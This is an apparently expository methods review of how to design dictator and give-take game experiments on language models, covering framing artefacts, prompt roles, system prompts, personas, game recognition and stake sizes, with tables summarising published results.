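where k is how many dollars the decider would sacrifice for one extra point of appropriateness. Consider a choice between keeping all of a $10 pot and splitting it equally. Keeping everything earns $5 more, so the decider will split only if k times the difference in appropriateness exceeds 5.

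Suppose k is 4 and people rate appropriateness from −1 to 1. If an equal split rates 0.8 and giving nothing rates −0.2, the difference of 1.0 is worth $4, and the decider keeps the money. If taking everything rates −0.8, the difference of 1.6 is worth $6.40, and the same decider splits. These ratings are invented, but they show how a person with fixed values could respond to the verb without being confused, because their preference depends on context.

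Capraro and Vanzo tested a similar idea with moral judgements. They asked 221 new participants how right or wrong each action was, and computed the difference between the ratings of the generous and the selfish action under each verb. Choices were more generous when this difference was larger. They also report that the ratings separate exactly the same pairs of verbs as the choices do, with identical significance levels. This agreement is automatic, because when a regression compares only two verbs, the rating difference takes only two values and is equivalent to a label for the verb. The overall relationship is better evidence, though it is based on only six verbs.

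The failed replications don't refute the norm account, which predicts an effect only if the wording changes what people think is appropriate and they care enough about that to change their choice. If a take frame left ratings of appropriateness unchanged, the account would correctly predict no effect. If the ratings changed a lot but choices stayed the same, that would count against the account. Distinguishing these cases requires a replication that records ratings as well as choices.

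The replications weaken the expectation that taking always seems worse than not giving. Without that expectation, researchers can't use the norm account to make predictions about a new prompt until they have collected the ratings. This is easy with a model, because they can ask for the ratings in separate conversations. But the ratings might reflect a common moral view that has no influence on the model's choices, so they are useful only if they predict how those choices change.

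### How a fixed answer passes or fails the test

A language model can pass the give-take test even if its answer does not depend on the verb, a problem that is less common in attentive people. Suppose a model answers 5 to any question about dividing $10. Under the give wording, the recipient gets $5. Under the take wording, the model takes $5, which leaves the recipient with the same amount.

Now suppose that the model always answers 3. It gives $3 under one wording, and under the other it takes $3 and leaves $7. The recipient's share rises from 30% to 70%, a framing effect of 40 percentage points with no preference behind it. For a pot of T and a fixed answer c, the apparent effect is

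share left when taking − share left when giving = (T − c)/T − c/T = 1 − 2c/T

A model that gives the same number under both wordings looks more generous when it takes, provided the number is below half the pot. Swope and colleagues and Krupka and Weber found a difference in the same direction in people, so a researcher could easily mistake the model's habit for a human-like aversion to taking. Even if only a quarter of runs produce the answer 3 under both wordings, and the division in the rest doesn't depend on the wording, the apparent effect is still 10 points.

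Misreading the verb produces the same pattern. A model that would leave the recipient $3 but reads "take" as "give" answers 3 under both wordings, like a model with a fixed answer. A model that would split the money equally can misread the verb in every run without changing its answers.

This matters because equal splits are common. Einwiller and colleagues used $10 as their default amount, and the DeepSeek and Claude models in their sample stayed close to an even split in every condition. If those models had also taken a give-take test, a perfect score would have been weak evidence that they took the wording into account.

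Varying the size of the pot helps only partly. *Sparks of Rationality* uses every whole-dollar pot from $5 to $15, which would reveal a model that always answers 5, because it would pass a give-take test only at $10. But a model that always answers half the pot would still pass at every even amount.

### A version that no fixed answer can pass

The solution is again to move the equal split away from the middle of the answer range. Suppose the decider has $1, the recipient has $2, and $7 is undivided. The prompt asks either how much of the $7 the decider gives to the recipient or how much it takes for itself.

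- If it gives x, the decider ends with 8 − x and the recipient with 2 + x.
- If it takes y, the decider ends with 1 + y and the recipient with 9 − y.

Both wordings offer the same eight whole-dollar allocations. An equal split requires giving $3 or taking $4. A model that answers c under both wordings leaves the recipient with 2 + c dollars when giving and 9 − c dollars when taking. These amounts are equal only if c is 3.5, so repeating the same whole number never produces the same allocation under both wordings.

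The table shows what the recipient would get from five kinds of respondent.

| Respondent | Give from $10 | Take from $10 | Give from $7 | Take from $7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers 5 | $5 | $5 | $7 | $4 |
| Always answers 3 | $3 | $7 | $5 | $6 |
| Wants an equal split | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Wants an equal split but reads "take" as "give" | $5 | $5 | $5 | $6 |
| Keeps as much as possible | $0 | $0 | $2 | $2 |

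The $7 version exposes two models that pass the ordinary test, one that always answers 5 and one that tries to split the money equally but misreads the verb. It doesn't distinguish that misreading from a fixed answer of 3, since both leave the recipient with $5 under the giving wording and $6 under the taking wording. To tell them apart, the researcher also needs to ask for both final payoffs. Taking $3 leaves the decider with $4 and the recipient with $6. A model that understood the prompt but answered 3 out of habit would report those amounts, while a model that misread the verb would report $5 each, which would reveal the error. In the ordinary $10 game, asking for payoffs wouldn't reveal a misreading by a model that splits equally, because $5 each is correct under both wordings.

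The same numbers can test the effect of ownership. The prompt can put the undivided $7 in the decider's account, so that the players start with $8 and $2, or in the recipient's, so that they start with $1 and $9. If the decider can move up to $7 in either case, the possible final allocations are the same. A difference that appears only when the $7 has an owner would suggest that the model responds to ownership rather than to the verb.

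For larger amounts, the undivided sum should be odd, so that no whole-dollar answer is exactly half of it. The players' combined holdings should also be odd, so that an equal split in whole dollars is possible. For a total of $100, the players could hold $10 and $19, with $71 undivided. A fixed answer of 50 would then leave the recipient with $69 under the give wording and $40 under the take wording.

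### Tests on language models

No published study seems to have given a language model both giving and taking versions of the dictator game with equivalent payoffs. The closest is Ma's *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (2024), which was later revised and extended. It covers GPT-4o and nine open models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3 families. All of these models were released in 2024, so the results may not describe current models well.

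Ma ran 10,000 trials with each model. In every trial, the model played a US resident with a randomly chosen profile and personality type. Both players started with the same sum, between $10 and $100, and the decider received an extra amount equal to that sum. In the "give" version, the decider could transfer all, some or none of the extra money to the recipient. The "take" version kept these options and also let the decider take some or all of the recipient's money.

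Despite its label, this comparison changes more than the wording, because the take version adds options, as List's did. If the sum is $100, the recipient ends up with $100 to $200 in the give version and $0 to $200 in the take version. A model that tends to choose larger payoffs for itself could transfer less on average simply because the take version offers larger ones.

The take version significantly lowered the share transferred by seven of the ten models and had no significant effect on the other three. Ma describes this as closely matching human behaviour, but later lists give-take framing among the manipulations that models respond to inconsistently. The first description fits the result better, because no model moved significantly in the opposite direction.

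Six of the ten models never took any money in the trials that Ma analysed. GPT-4o never took more than $20, and only Llama-3.1-8B came near the limit, with one transfer of −$85. Since only four models ever took money, at least three of the seven that transferred less must have cut their gifts without taking any. Some people in List's experiment similarly stopped giving but didn't take the dollar.

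However, Ma analysed only the trials in which the model correctly calculated both final payoffs, so any trial in which a model took money but miscalculated would have been excluded. Of the six models that apparently never took, only Gemma 2 27B and Llama-3.1-70B calculated correctly in more than 55% of their trials. The regressions also control for the kinds of words in the model's explanation. The take wording may have changed those words, so the regressions could understate or distort its effect.

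Llama-3.1-70B calculated the payoffs correctly in 96% of trials, while Qwen2.5-7B did so in only 5%. All five models with 14 billion parameters or fewer were right less than half the time, compared with 54% to 96% for the larger open models and GPT-4o. These results are direct evidence that a dictator game can require considerable capability. The error rates probably overstate how often models would misread a simpler version, because each payoff combined a starting sum, an extra sum and a transfer, and the models had to report the totals without showing their working.

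### Predicting people is a different task

Ma also had each model predict what a person with the given profile would do. The take version again lowered transfers in seven models, but it raised them in two. Comprehension also changed with the task. Gemma 2 27B calculated the payoffs correctly in 83% of trials when it made the choice itself but in only 23% when it predicted someone else's, although the arithmetic was the same. The prompts are also somewhat ambiguous, since they tell the model to predict behaviour and then ask how much the decision-maker "should" transfer.

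An earlier study, *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023), only asked GPT-4 to predict human choices in dictator games with and without an option to take. GPT-4 appears to have predicted that when people could also take, the share giving something would fall from 77.4% to 55.5% and the share giving half would fall from 23.6% to 8.5%. Both changes are in the right direction. But GPT-4 predicted an average transfer of 0.176, while the human average was −0.167, meaning people took more than they gave.

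This result is now mainly of historical interest, and it is not evidence of what GPT-4 itself prefers. A model could correctly predict that people take money when they can, yet take none itself. It could also give half as a dictator only because it predicts that people do. Researchers who want the model's own choice should ask for it directly and test its forecasts of human behavior in a separate experiment.

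Other allocation studies use prompts about giving or dividing. The example prompt in *Sparks of Rationality* asks how much the model will give, and Zhang and colleagues ask it to divide $100. These prompts don't show how the same models would answer if asked how much they would take.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that the effect could be large. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between a safe and a risky option under gain or loss wording. All six chose the safe option less often under loss wording, with gaps of 27 to 79 percentage points. Access to four information cards cut the gap for GPT-4.1 from 62 points to 4, but the gap for GPT-4o-mini rose from 60 to 66. Risky choice involves no recipient, so these figures can't be used to predict a give-take effect. They suggest, however, that stating more of the facts may reduce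 some wording effects without removing them in every model.

### Which wording to use

A study that compares models with people should include a give frame, because the human average of about 28% comes mainly from games in which the dictator starts with the money and gives some away. For comparing models with one another, a neutral prompt that asks for a division and states both payoffs is probably better, because it avoids the moral associations of "give" and "take". Researchers can then test the two verbs separately, using the unequal holdings described above.

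The giving and taking prompts should be identical except for that wording. A take frame implies that the recipient keeps everything unless the model acts, and this default may work like a suggested answer. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* found that default values had less influence when phrased as permission and more when phrased as an instruction. A prompt with "may give" should therefore not be paired with one with "decide how much to take", since the first is permission and the second is an instruction.

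A morally loaded verb such as "steal" is a poor choice for the main measurement but a useful control. If a model's choices change under "steal" but not under "take", the experiment can evidently detect a moral wording effect, which makes the give-take result more informative. If even "steal" changes nothing, the model may have a firm preference over outcomes, or it may be ignoring the verb. The $7 version can help distinguish these two explanations.

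## Setting the model's role, system prompt and situation

A prompt describes the payoffs and also gives the model a role, such as a player dividing its own money, an adviser to somebody else, a 54-year-old secretary from Georgia, or just "a helpful assistant". Some of these roles can change the model's answer a great deal even when the payoffs stay the same.

### Playing and advising

Unlike a player who gives away $50, an adviser who recommends the same gift loses nothing, because the money belongs to the client. If a player values an allocation at s + w·o, where s is the player's own payoff, o is the other party's payoff and w is the weight on o, an adviser has to replace s with the client's payoff c. The adviser might then value the allocation at c + v·o, where v need not equal w. A generous person could give half of their own money to a stranger and still advise a client to keep everything,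 because the client asked for help.

The invariance test doesn't apply when a study compares these two roles, because the test requires the payoffs to self and other to match, and an adviser is neither party.

People may not want a delegate to be stingier than they would be themselves. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, 1,153 people in the UK rated how appropriate it would be to split £10 in each of 11 ways. Half read that a person made the split, and half read that a language model made it on that person's behalf. Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common rating, so their answers reflect shared norms more than private opinions. The group that read about the model rated the offers as less appropriate overall, but both groups considered the same split most appropriate.

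### The perspective experiment

Cook and colleagues compared three prompts for their dictator game.

- The first-person prompt says that a pot "must be divided between us", and the model chooses what share to offer the user.
- The player prompt describes a bargaining game between Player A and Player B, and then makes the model Player A.
- The adviser prompt describes the same bargaining game but asks the model to help Player A choose. It adds that Player A wants the highest possible number of points.

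They collected 120 responses from each of ten open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. For each model, they fitted the regression

p = β₀ + β₁ × perspective + β₂ × pot size + β₃ × rationale + ε

where p is the share offered and the rationale term records whether the prompt asked for an explanation. The adviser prompt is the reference case, so β₀ is roughly the share a model recommends as an adviser. The table adds the perspective coefficients to it. It leaves out the pot-size terms, which round to zero.

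| Model | Advises Player A | Plays Player A | Divides the pot with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
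| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |

Noise does not plausibly explain the largest differences. The regression accounts for about 89% of the variation in Mistral Small 3.1's answers and 90% in Scout's, and perspective accounts for nearly all of that explained variation.

The role can change which of two models is more generous. Phi 4 is far more generous than Mistral Small 3.2 when both act as advisers, but slightly less generous when both act as Player A.

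However, the adviser prompt changes the goal as well as the role. If Player A wants the most points, the correct recommendation is to give Player B zero, however much the model values Player B's payoff. A recommendation of 1% therefore follows the instructions and is weak evidence of how much the model values that payoff.

This makes the adviser prompt useful as a comprehension check, and several models do badly on it. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 advise a client who has asked for as many points as possible to give away more than half the pot. They may have misunderstood what a refusal does, put fairness above the client's stated goal, or defaulted to "about half". They and Mistral v0.3 are among the models whose answers change least between roles, but this consistency may reflect inattention to the prompt rather than a stable preference.

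A researcher needs two more prompts to separate the effect of the role from that of the goal. One would tell the model that it is Player A and should get as many points as possible, and the other would ask it to advise Player A without stating a goal. If Scout still recommended 1% in response to the second prompt, the role would matter, but if it recommended 45%, the stated goal would explain the drop to 1%.

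The two prompts that make the model a player also differ in the recipient, who is the user in the first-person version and a stranger, Player B, in the other. Developers train assistants to please users, and Cook and colleagues warn that this can make a model favour agreeable answers over payoffs. If this training explained the offers, models should give more to the user than to Player B. Maverick does, offering the user 20% and Player B 2%. But both Mistral Small models give the user much less than Player B, so training to please users can't explain the pattern in general. The textbook names "Player A" and "Player B" may lead those models to give a textbook answer, though both offer almost nothing in the adviser prompt, which uses the same names.

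### The currency trade

The disguised game in the same study is best read as another advising task. A $201,000 position replaces the pot, and a trader may sell it at a discount of p or, if the buyer declines, at the market price. The payoffs are as follows, where T is the value of the pot or position.

| Outcome | Player A gets | Player B gets | Trader gets | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer accepted | (1 − p)T | pT | (1 − p)T | pT |
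| Offer refused | T | 0 | T | 0 |

The columns match only if the buyer can resell the position for its full value. The trader's $201,000 is already net of transaction costs, but the prompt doesn't mention the buyer's costs. If reselling costs the buyer 1%, the buyer gains (p − 0.01)T, so a discount below 1% leaves the buyer worse off than refusing. This small departure from the original game can't explain why a model would offer nothing instead of half.

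Other differences matter more. The original prompt says the players "must divide" a pot, which suggests both have some claim to it, whereas the trader already owns the position. Giving the buyer half would mean selling something worth $201,000 for $100,500. In a market, a fair price usually means the market price, so even a trader who cares about fairness may see no reason to offer a discount. The model is also advising someone whose job is to make money.

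Offers from both Llama 4 models fell to zero in this version. But Scout already recommended only 1% as an undisguised adviser, and Maverick offered only about 2% as either adviser or Player A, so the trade could hardly lower their offers further.

The other models' results are harder to interpret. Cook and colleagues report regressions of the trading game for five of them, but these use the logarithm of the pot, so the intercepts apply to a pot of $1. Phi 4's intercept of 0.42, for example, is not its typical offer for a position worth $201,000.

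In one of two simpler disguises of the game, a user who has come back from Japan with yen asks what discount to give an acquaintance who wants to buy them. Phi 4 recommended about 53%, almost the same as in the undisguised game. OLMo 2's recommendation fell from 53% to 39%, and to about 17% when the prompt also asked for a rationale. Recommendations from the two Phi 4 reasoning models fell to 16% and 13%.

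The other disguise, in which a landlord may reduce a tenant's rent, made Gemma 3 more generous. It offered nothing in the ordinary dictator game but gave a rent reduction of about 12% or 13% in both landlord versions. A landlord might offer that much to keep a good tenant, so the model may have chosen a figure that suits the story. In one version, the model also had to answer the tenant's question of how much the landlord is likely to offer, so its answer is a prediction about somebody else.

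The landlord result makes it hard to argue that a disguise removes politeness and reveals an underlying selfish preference. Cook and colleagues also acknowledge that their disguises took a lot of trial and error. Researchers who keep looking for a story that lowers offers will probably find one, but its success is weak evidence of what an average disguise would do.

### Why the offers fall

Cook and colleagues mention social distance as one explanation, and an institutional buyer is about as distant as a recipient can be. One version of the yen prompt tests this directly by replacing the acquaintance with the user's best friend. The friend's discount was within about 2 percentage points of the acquaintance's in all five models, and Gemma 3 gave neither a discount. The estimates are rough, and for Phi 4 they are compatible with a difference of several points in either direction. Even so, friendship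 should have had a clearer effect if social distance were the main cause. The Llama 4 models also fell to zero across the yen versions, so Scout apparently recommended no discount even for a best friend.

A trader's professional duty fits the currency trade better. Traders are supposed to get a good price, so telling one to give money away is bad advice. The yen versions have no trader, but the model is still advising someone on what to charge. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the seller wants to share the value of the position equally with the buyer would test this account. If the model then recommends 50%, it understood the payoffs and had assumed a different goal. If it still recommends zero, it has probably missed that the discount transfers money to the buyer.

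Another experiment in the study gives this account some indirect support. Cook and colleagues computed control vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that researchers can strengthen or weaken to steer its answers. They built the vectors from pairs of currency-trade prompts that described the model as either "rationally optimizing" or "fair and equitable". In the undisguised first-person game, the vectors moved offers considerably, and at extreme settings even Gemma 3 shifted towards an equal split. In the currency trade, the shifts were slight. Cook and colleagues attribute this to social distance, but the shifts would also be slight if being fair in a trade means charging the market price.

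Their remaining explanation is that the disguise works partly by steering models away from the academic literature on dictator and ultimatum games. Such steering probably isn't needed to lower Scout's offer, because the adviser prompt keeps the pot, the players and the words "bargaining game", and the offer still falls to 1%. A disguise isn't always enough to lower offers either, since Phi 4 gave about the same share when selling yen as when dividing a pot.

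### Recognising a famous game

Recognition is still a serious confound in allocation studies, because a model that recognises the dictator game can base its answer on training text about it. Changing the story may not prevent this. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models played disguised versions of well-known games such as tic-tac-toe and Nim. They named the original game in a substantial fraction of their reasoning summaries when the disguise was mild, and much less often when it was heavier. These counts are a lower bound on recognition, because a model can recognise a game without naming it.

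A researcher could ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the game. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with twelve open-weight models and several classic games. The models' ability to name a game did not predict how they played it. Whether a model says it knows the game is therefore not a good reason to trust or discard its answers.

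A more informative test changes the payoffs so that the remembered answer is no longer the best one. Bin Tareaf did this in an ultimatum game over 100 points by giving the responder 40 points, instead of nothing, for refusing an offer. A responder who wants points should refuse any offer below 40. Of the twelve models tested, only a version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled to 7 billion parameters had its threshold at 40. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, even though refusing would have earned it more. Human responders typically start refusing at around a third of the pot, so the model seems to have reproduced a human threshold that no longer suited the payoffs. All twelve run on a single consumer graphics card, and larger models may do better.

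The same study suggests that models don't simply copy the human dictator average. Bin Tareaf counted a model as matching people if its average gift was statistically within 5 percentage points of 28%, and none of the twelve models met that criterion. Their gifts may instead reflect a memorized norm of equal splits, or memorized ultimatum offers that people tend to accept.

One or two words can be enough to produce a familiar answer. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. When the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models cooperated 100% of the time or close to it, even after the researchers changed the framing and rescaled the payoffs. When the options were renamed "Circle" and "Square", all four models switched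 to a noisy mixture of the two. The original labels may have had this effect because they identified the game, or just because "cooperate" sounds like the right thing to do.

That experiment also shows a better way to disguise the game, which is to change one feature at a time. The currency trade changes the names, the owner, the recipient, the role and the meaning of p all at once, so it can't show which of them lowers the offer. A sensible first step would be to keep the original game and replace only "bargaining game", "Player A" and "Player B" with unfamiliar terms.

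### Personas

A persona is an identity for the model to act out. Cook and colleagues took 60 personas from a synthetic dataset that NVIDIA designed to resemble the US population. Each persona included details such as age, occupation and home town. They placed the description in either the system prompt or the user's message and collected about 25,000 responses from each model.

The persona and its location explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, compared with 1% to 6% for the other six models in that regression. Gemma 3 offered nothing without a persona but usually offered something with one, so its offer of zero in the ordinary game was less stable than it appeared. Moving the same persona text from one location to the other changed its average offer by about 18 percentage points.

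The figures for the other models could be low even if personas changed their offers considerably, because the figures also depend on how much offers vary for other reasons. Suppose half the personas raise a model's offers by 5 points and the other half lower them by 5. If the offers otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the personas explain 20% of the variance. With a standard deviation of 25, they explain only about 4%, even though each persona still shifts offers by 5 points.

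Models can respond to a persona's layout as well as its content. Bin Tareaf tested both in games with more than one decision-maker. A self-interested persona eliminated cooperation in Gemma 2 and Qwen3-8B, which is a reasonable response to being told to act selfishly. But presenting a persona as a table instead of a sentence raised Qwen2.5-7B's contributions to a shared fund by 21 percentage points. Across the whole study, changes to what the models were told altered behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, while changes to presentation did so in 8 of 71. Content therefore mattered more often, but researchers who use personas should still test at least two layouts.

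### The system prompts in *Benevolent Dictators?*

Einwiller and colleagues made the system prompt one of their main variables, whereas many studies leave it at a default and vary only the user's message. They tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x7B, all of which newer models have since replaced.

The study tested eight system prompts. One was empty, three were very short, such as "You are an assistant", and four were long prompts from the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini products. The product prompts came from a public collection on GitHub, with variables such as the date removed. Several belonged to a different model version from the one tested. The Grok prompt, for example, is listed under Grok 2.

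Einwiller and colleagues always used the user's message to ask the model to divide $10 with another participant, in one of ten neutral wordings. They wrote the wordings by hand because they doubted that a language model's rewordings would stay neutral.

The short prompts made little difference, except to Mixtral. The DeepSeek prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama markedly more generous, and the Grok prompt did the same for Gemini, GPT and Llama. The Claude prompt had no significant effect on any model. When models did not split evenly, they usually gave away more than half, although Qwen tended to keep more for itself.

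The size of these effects is hard to judge because Einwiller and colleagues present them in plots and words, without numerical effect sizes. Their descriptions also conflict. They list Llama among the models that two of the prompts changed substantially, but also cite it as a model that did not significantly change its splits. They describe a marked shift in DeepSeek, but also say that it stayed very close to an even split in every setting. The evidence is more consistent for Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini.

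The method could also exaggerate generosity. Each model converted its own reply into numbers, so a model that mixed up who kept what would record a selfish reply as generous. Checking a sample of replies by hand would show how often this happened.

Einwiller and colleagues also counted epistemic markers in the replies, such as "I think" and "definitely", which signal how committed a speaker is to a claim. They counted discourse markers, such as "because" and "therefore", and if-clauses as a rough measure of how much a model justified its choice. Under every system prompt, DeepSeek used more discourse markers, and more varied ones, when it proposed an even split than when it favoured one side. DeepSeek also used a wider range of epistemic markers than the other models, while GPT and Mixtral used relatively few.

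They interpret DeepSeek's language as a sign of deeper reasoning, but the counts don't establish this. A model can write "because" often as a matter of style. DeepSeek also rarely chose an uneven split, so there were probably few uneven replies to compare.

### Looking for a neutral baseline

Leaving out the system prompt may not reveal a model's natural answer, because the chat template, the code that formats a conversation before it reaches the model, can add a default prompt. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, the Qwen2.5 models have a default system prompt that identifies the model as Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud, and calls it a helpful assistant. Qwen dropped this default starting with Qwen3, according to its documentation. A researcher who compares the two generations without a system prompt may therefore be telling only the older model that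 it is a helpful assistant.

This could affect the experiment by Einwiller and colleagues, which included a Qwen2.5 model. Their empty condition may have depended on whether the software sent an empty message or no message. Researchers who run models themselves can avoid the ambiguity by saving the exact text the model receives. Those who use a company's online service may not be able to see that text.

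A model can show a strong tendency even without added instructions. *General Social Agents* tested GPT-4o this way on six simple dictator games, in which the model chose between two allocations called "Left" and "Right".

*General Social Agents* (2025) reports 1,000 answers for each game. GPT-4o strongly favoured "Right" in nearly every game, whereas people's choices were more balanced. This may be a tendency to pick a certain label or position, and removing instructions did not prevent it.

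Published studies also use different prompts as neutral ones. Zhang and colleagues tell the model, "You are a decision maker. You are paired with another player." The dictator game in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* starts with "You are a helpful assistant", followed by the user message "Hi, let's play a game". The assistant role implies someone to help, which the decision maker role doesn't, and the greeting presents the money as part of a game. If two studies report that the same model gives different amounts, these openings could be the reason.

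Telling a model to be neutral doesn't stop the identity it is given from affecting its preferences. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), system prompts told ChatGPT-4o to be neutral and said either that it was ChatGPT or, falsely, that it was Gemini. Its average preference for GPT over Gemini was 0.86 when it was told it was ChatGPT and 0.02 when it was told it was Gemini. Product prompts often name the product, so giving one company's prompt to another company's model may change the model's apparent identity as well as its instructions.

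*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) found a similar problem in thirteen models. The researchers changed one trait in a persona, such as its attitude to time, and measured whether unrelated everyday choices changed too. When the prompt said that the persona had no preference about those choices, between 51% and 81% of them still shifted by more than the study's threshold. When the prompt stated a definite preference, almost none did. None of the choices involved dividing money, but the results suggest that adding "you have no particular view about sharing" to a dictator game prompt wouldn't stop the rest of the prompt from influencing how much the model gives, and that stating a definite view would decide the answer in advance.

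The best baseline therefore depends on the research question. To learn how a product treats other people's interests, the researcher should use its own system prompt. To compare models, it is better to test them all with the same few prompts, including an explicitly empty one, a short assistant prompt and a short decision-maker prompt, and to report every result. If one model gives more than another under all of them, the ranking doesn't depend on which of these prompts is used. If the order changes, as it does for Phi 4 and Mistral Small 3.2 when they switch from advising to playing, the researcher can only say which model is more generous in a particular role.

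## Setting the amount, the currency and the starting wealth

A dictator game prompt also has to state a sum to divide, and it usually names a currency. The model never receives the money, but the size of the sum can greatly change the share it gives away. When Polachek and colleagues varied the sum in their dictator game, GPT-5.1 gave away 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 rupees and 47% of 200,000 rupees.

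### What a stake means when nobody gets paid

A model could give a smaller share of a larger pot because it has learned from human writing that people do, or because it is playing a character for whom the larger pot is a fortune. In both cases, it would be responding to what the money is worth. The share could also shrink because the model tends to answer with a particular number, regardless of what the money is worth. For example, a model that tends to answer "100" would give half of $200 but a tenth of $1,000.

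Some researchers tell the model that the money is real. Polachek and colleagues promise that all earnings "will be paid to you, in cash". One of the printed examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning still describes the task as "a hypothetical scenario". A promise of payment may therefore have little more effect than asking the model to imagine being paid.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* tested four models on budget tasks with and without a payment rule. In the social version, each model divided 100 points between itself and another agent 25 times, at exchange rates that changed from round to round. Removing the payment rule made no substantial difference to how well the 25 choices fitted a single set of preferences.

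A model can be perfectly consistent both with and without promised payment, yet differ in how much it gives. For example, it could always give away half its points when promised payment and a quarter when promised nothing. Nobody seems to have compared hypothetical with supposedly real payment in a dictator game played by models.

### Separating the numeral, the currency, the value and the wealth

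The numeral and currency label in "20,000 rupees" together imply a real value. How large that value seems also depends on the decider's wealth. The sum is about $239 at the exchange rate that Polachek and colleagues give, but it was about 1,600 hours' wages in the Indian villages where the original human experiment took place. The prompt doesn't specify where the model's character lives, so the model could reasonably treat the sum as either modest or enormous.

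An experiment that uses only rupees can't separate the effect of the numeral from the effect of the value, because raising one raises the other. A small factorial design that crosses two numerals with three labels partly separates them.

| Numeral | Rupees | Dollars | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Worth about $0.24 | Worth $20 | No stated value |
| 20,000 | Worth about $239 | Worth $20,000 | No stated value |

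In the points column, only the numeral changes. In the rupee column, the numeral and the value change together. If the numeral has the same effect in both columns, then

effect of value = change in share from 20 to 20,000 rupees − change in share from 20 to 20,000 points

For example, if the share given falls by 10 percentage points when the amount is in rupees and by 8 percentage points when it is in points, the rupees' value accounts for only 2 of the 10 percentage points. The same calculation works for dollars.

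The dollar and rupee prompts in a row differ in value as well as label, since $20 is worth about 84 times as much as 20 rupees. To compare the labels at roughly equal value, the researcher can add a prompt with a pot of $239, which is worth about as much as 20,000 rupees. The researcher can then use the points column to estimate how much of any difference between those two prompts comes from the smaller numeral.

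Using points with a stated exchange rate gives a cleaner test of the effect of the pot's value, because the numeral and label stay the same while the value changes. A pot of 20,000 points could be worth 20,000 rupees in one prompt and 20 rupees in another. But the model has to do an extra conversion, so a comprehension check becomes more important.

The prompt can omit the wealth sentence, state that the decider has nothing, or state that the decider already has ten times the pot. Crossing these three options with the six cells in the table gives 18 conditions. At 150 replies per condition, that is 2,700 replies per model, slightly fewer than Polachek and colleagues requested for their two-game comparison.

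Each stake also needs a separate conversation. *Homo-silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2025) asked four older models to play three Prisoner's Dilemma games in a single query, with stakes of 100, 200 and 400 yen in varying order. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro cooperated most in the first game and least in the last, regardless of the stake. If the games had always appeared in the same order, this effect would have looked like a response to the stakes.

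### How people respond to larger stakes

The original experiment in the Indian villages, which Andersen and colleagues published in 2011, is the best-known human benchmark. Its 916 participants played the ultimatum game for pots of 20 to 20,000 rupees, or roughly $0.41 to $410 at the time. The average offer fell from 24% of the pot at 20 rupees to 17% at 200, 14% at 2,000 and 12% at 20,000, according to the figures that Polachek and colleagues reproduce. The amount offered still rose from about 5 rupees to about 2,400.

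The evidence is weakest for the largest amount, 20,000 rupees. Only 24 proposers divided it, and the final drop, from 14% to 12%, was not statistically significant.

Responders were less likely to reject low offers at high stakes, so proposers who anticipated this could safely offer less. The decline therefore doesn't show that people care less about others when more money is involved. A dictator game would remove this strategic motive, because the recipient can't reject the offer, but Andersen and colleagues did not run one.

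*Playing with words* cites a meta-analysis of both games by Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019) as some evidence that the size of the stakes has a weak effect, and that people may become less altruistic when the stakes are very high. A model that gave the same share of $10 and $100, or a slightly smaller share of a very large pot, would therefore not be especially unlike people.

### From 20 to 200,000 rupees

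Polachek and colleagues added the highest stake, 200,000 rupees, to the original four. The table shows the average share each model gave in the dictator game at each stake.

| Model | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 20.7% | 19.6% | 12.7% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4 | 49.0% | 48.3% | 49.7% | 47.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 48.2% | 46.1% | 42.7% | 46.8% | 47.3% |
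| GPT-5.1 | 45.7% | 38.5% | 12.7% | 26.7% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.5% | 14.4% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.4% | 22.7% | 24.8% | 13.1% | 16.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 25.4% | 47.0% | 30.9% | 44.8% | 24.8% |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.5% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 gave about the same share at every stake. Most of the other models' gifts rose and fell as the stake changed, and chance can't explain the larger swings, since almost every average comes from 300 replies and the standard errors are all below 2 percentage points. An average across all ten models would hide most of this variation, because it stays between about 21% and 30%.

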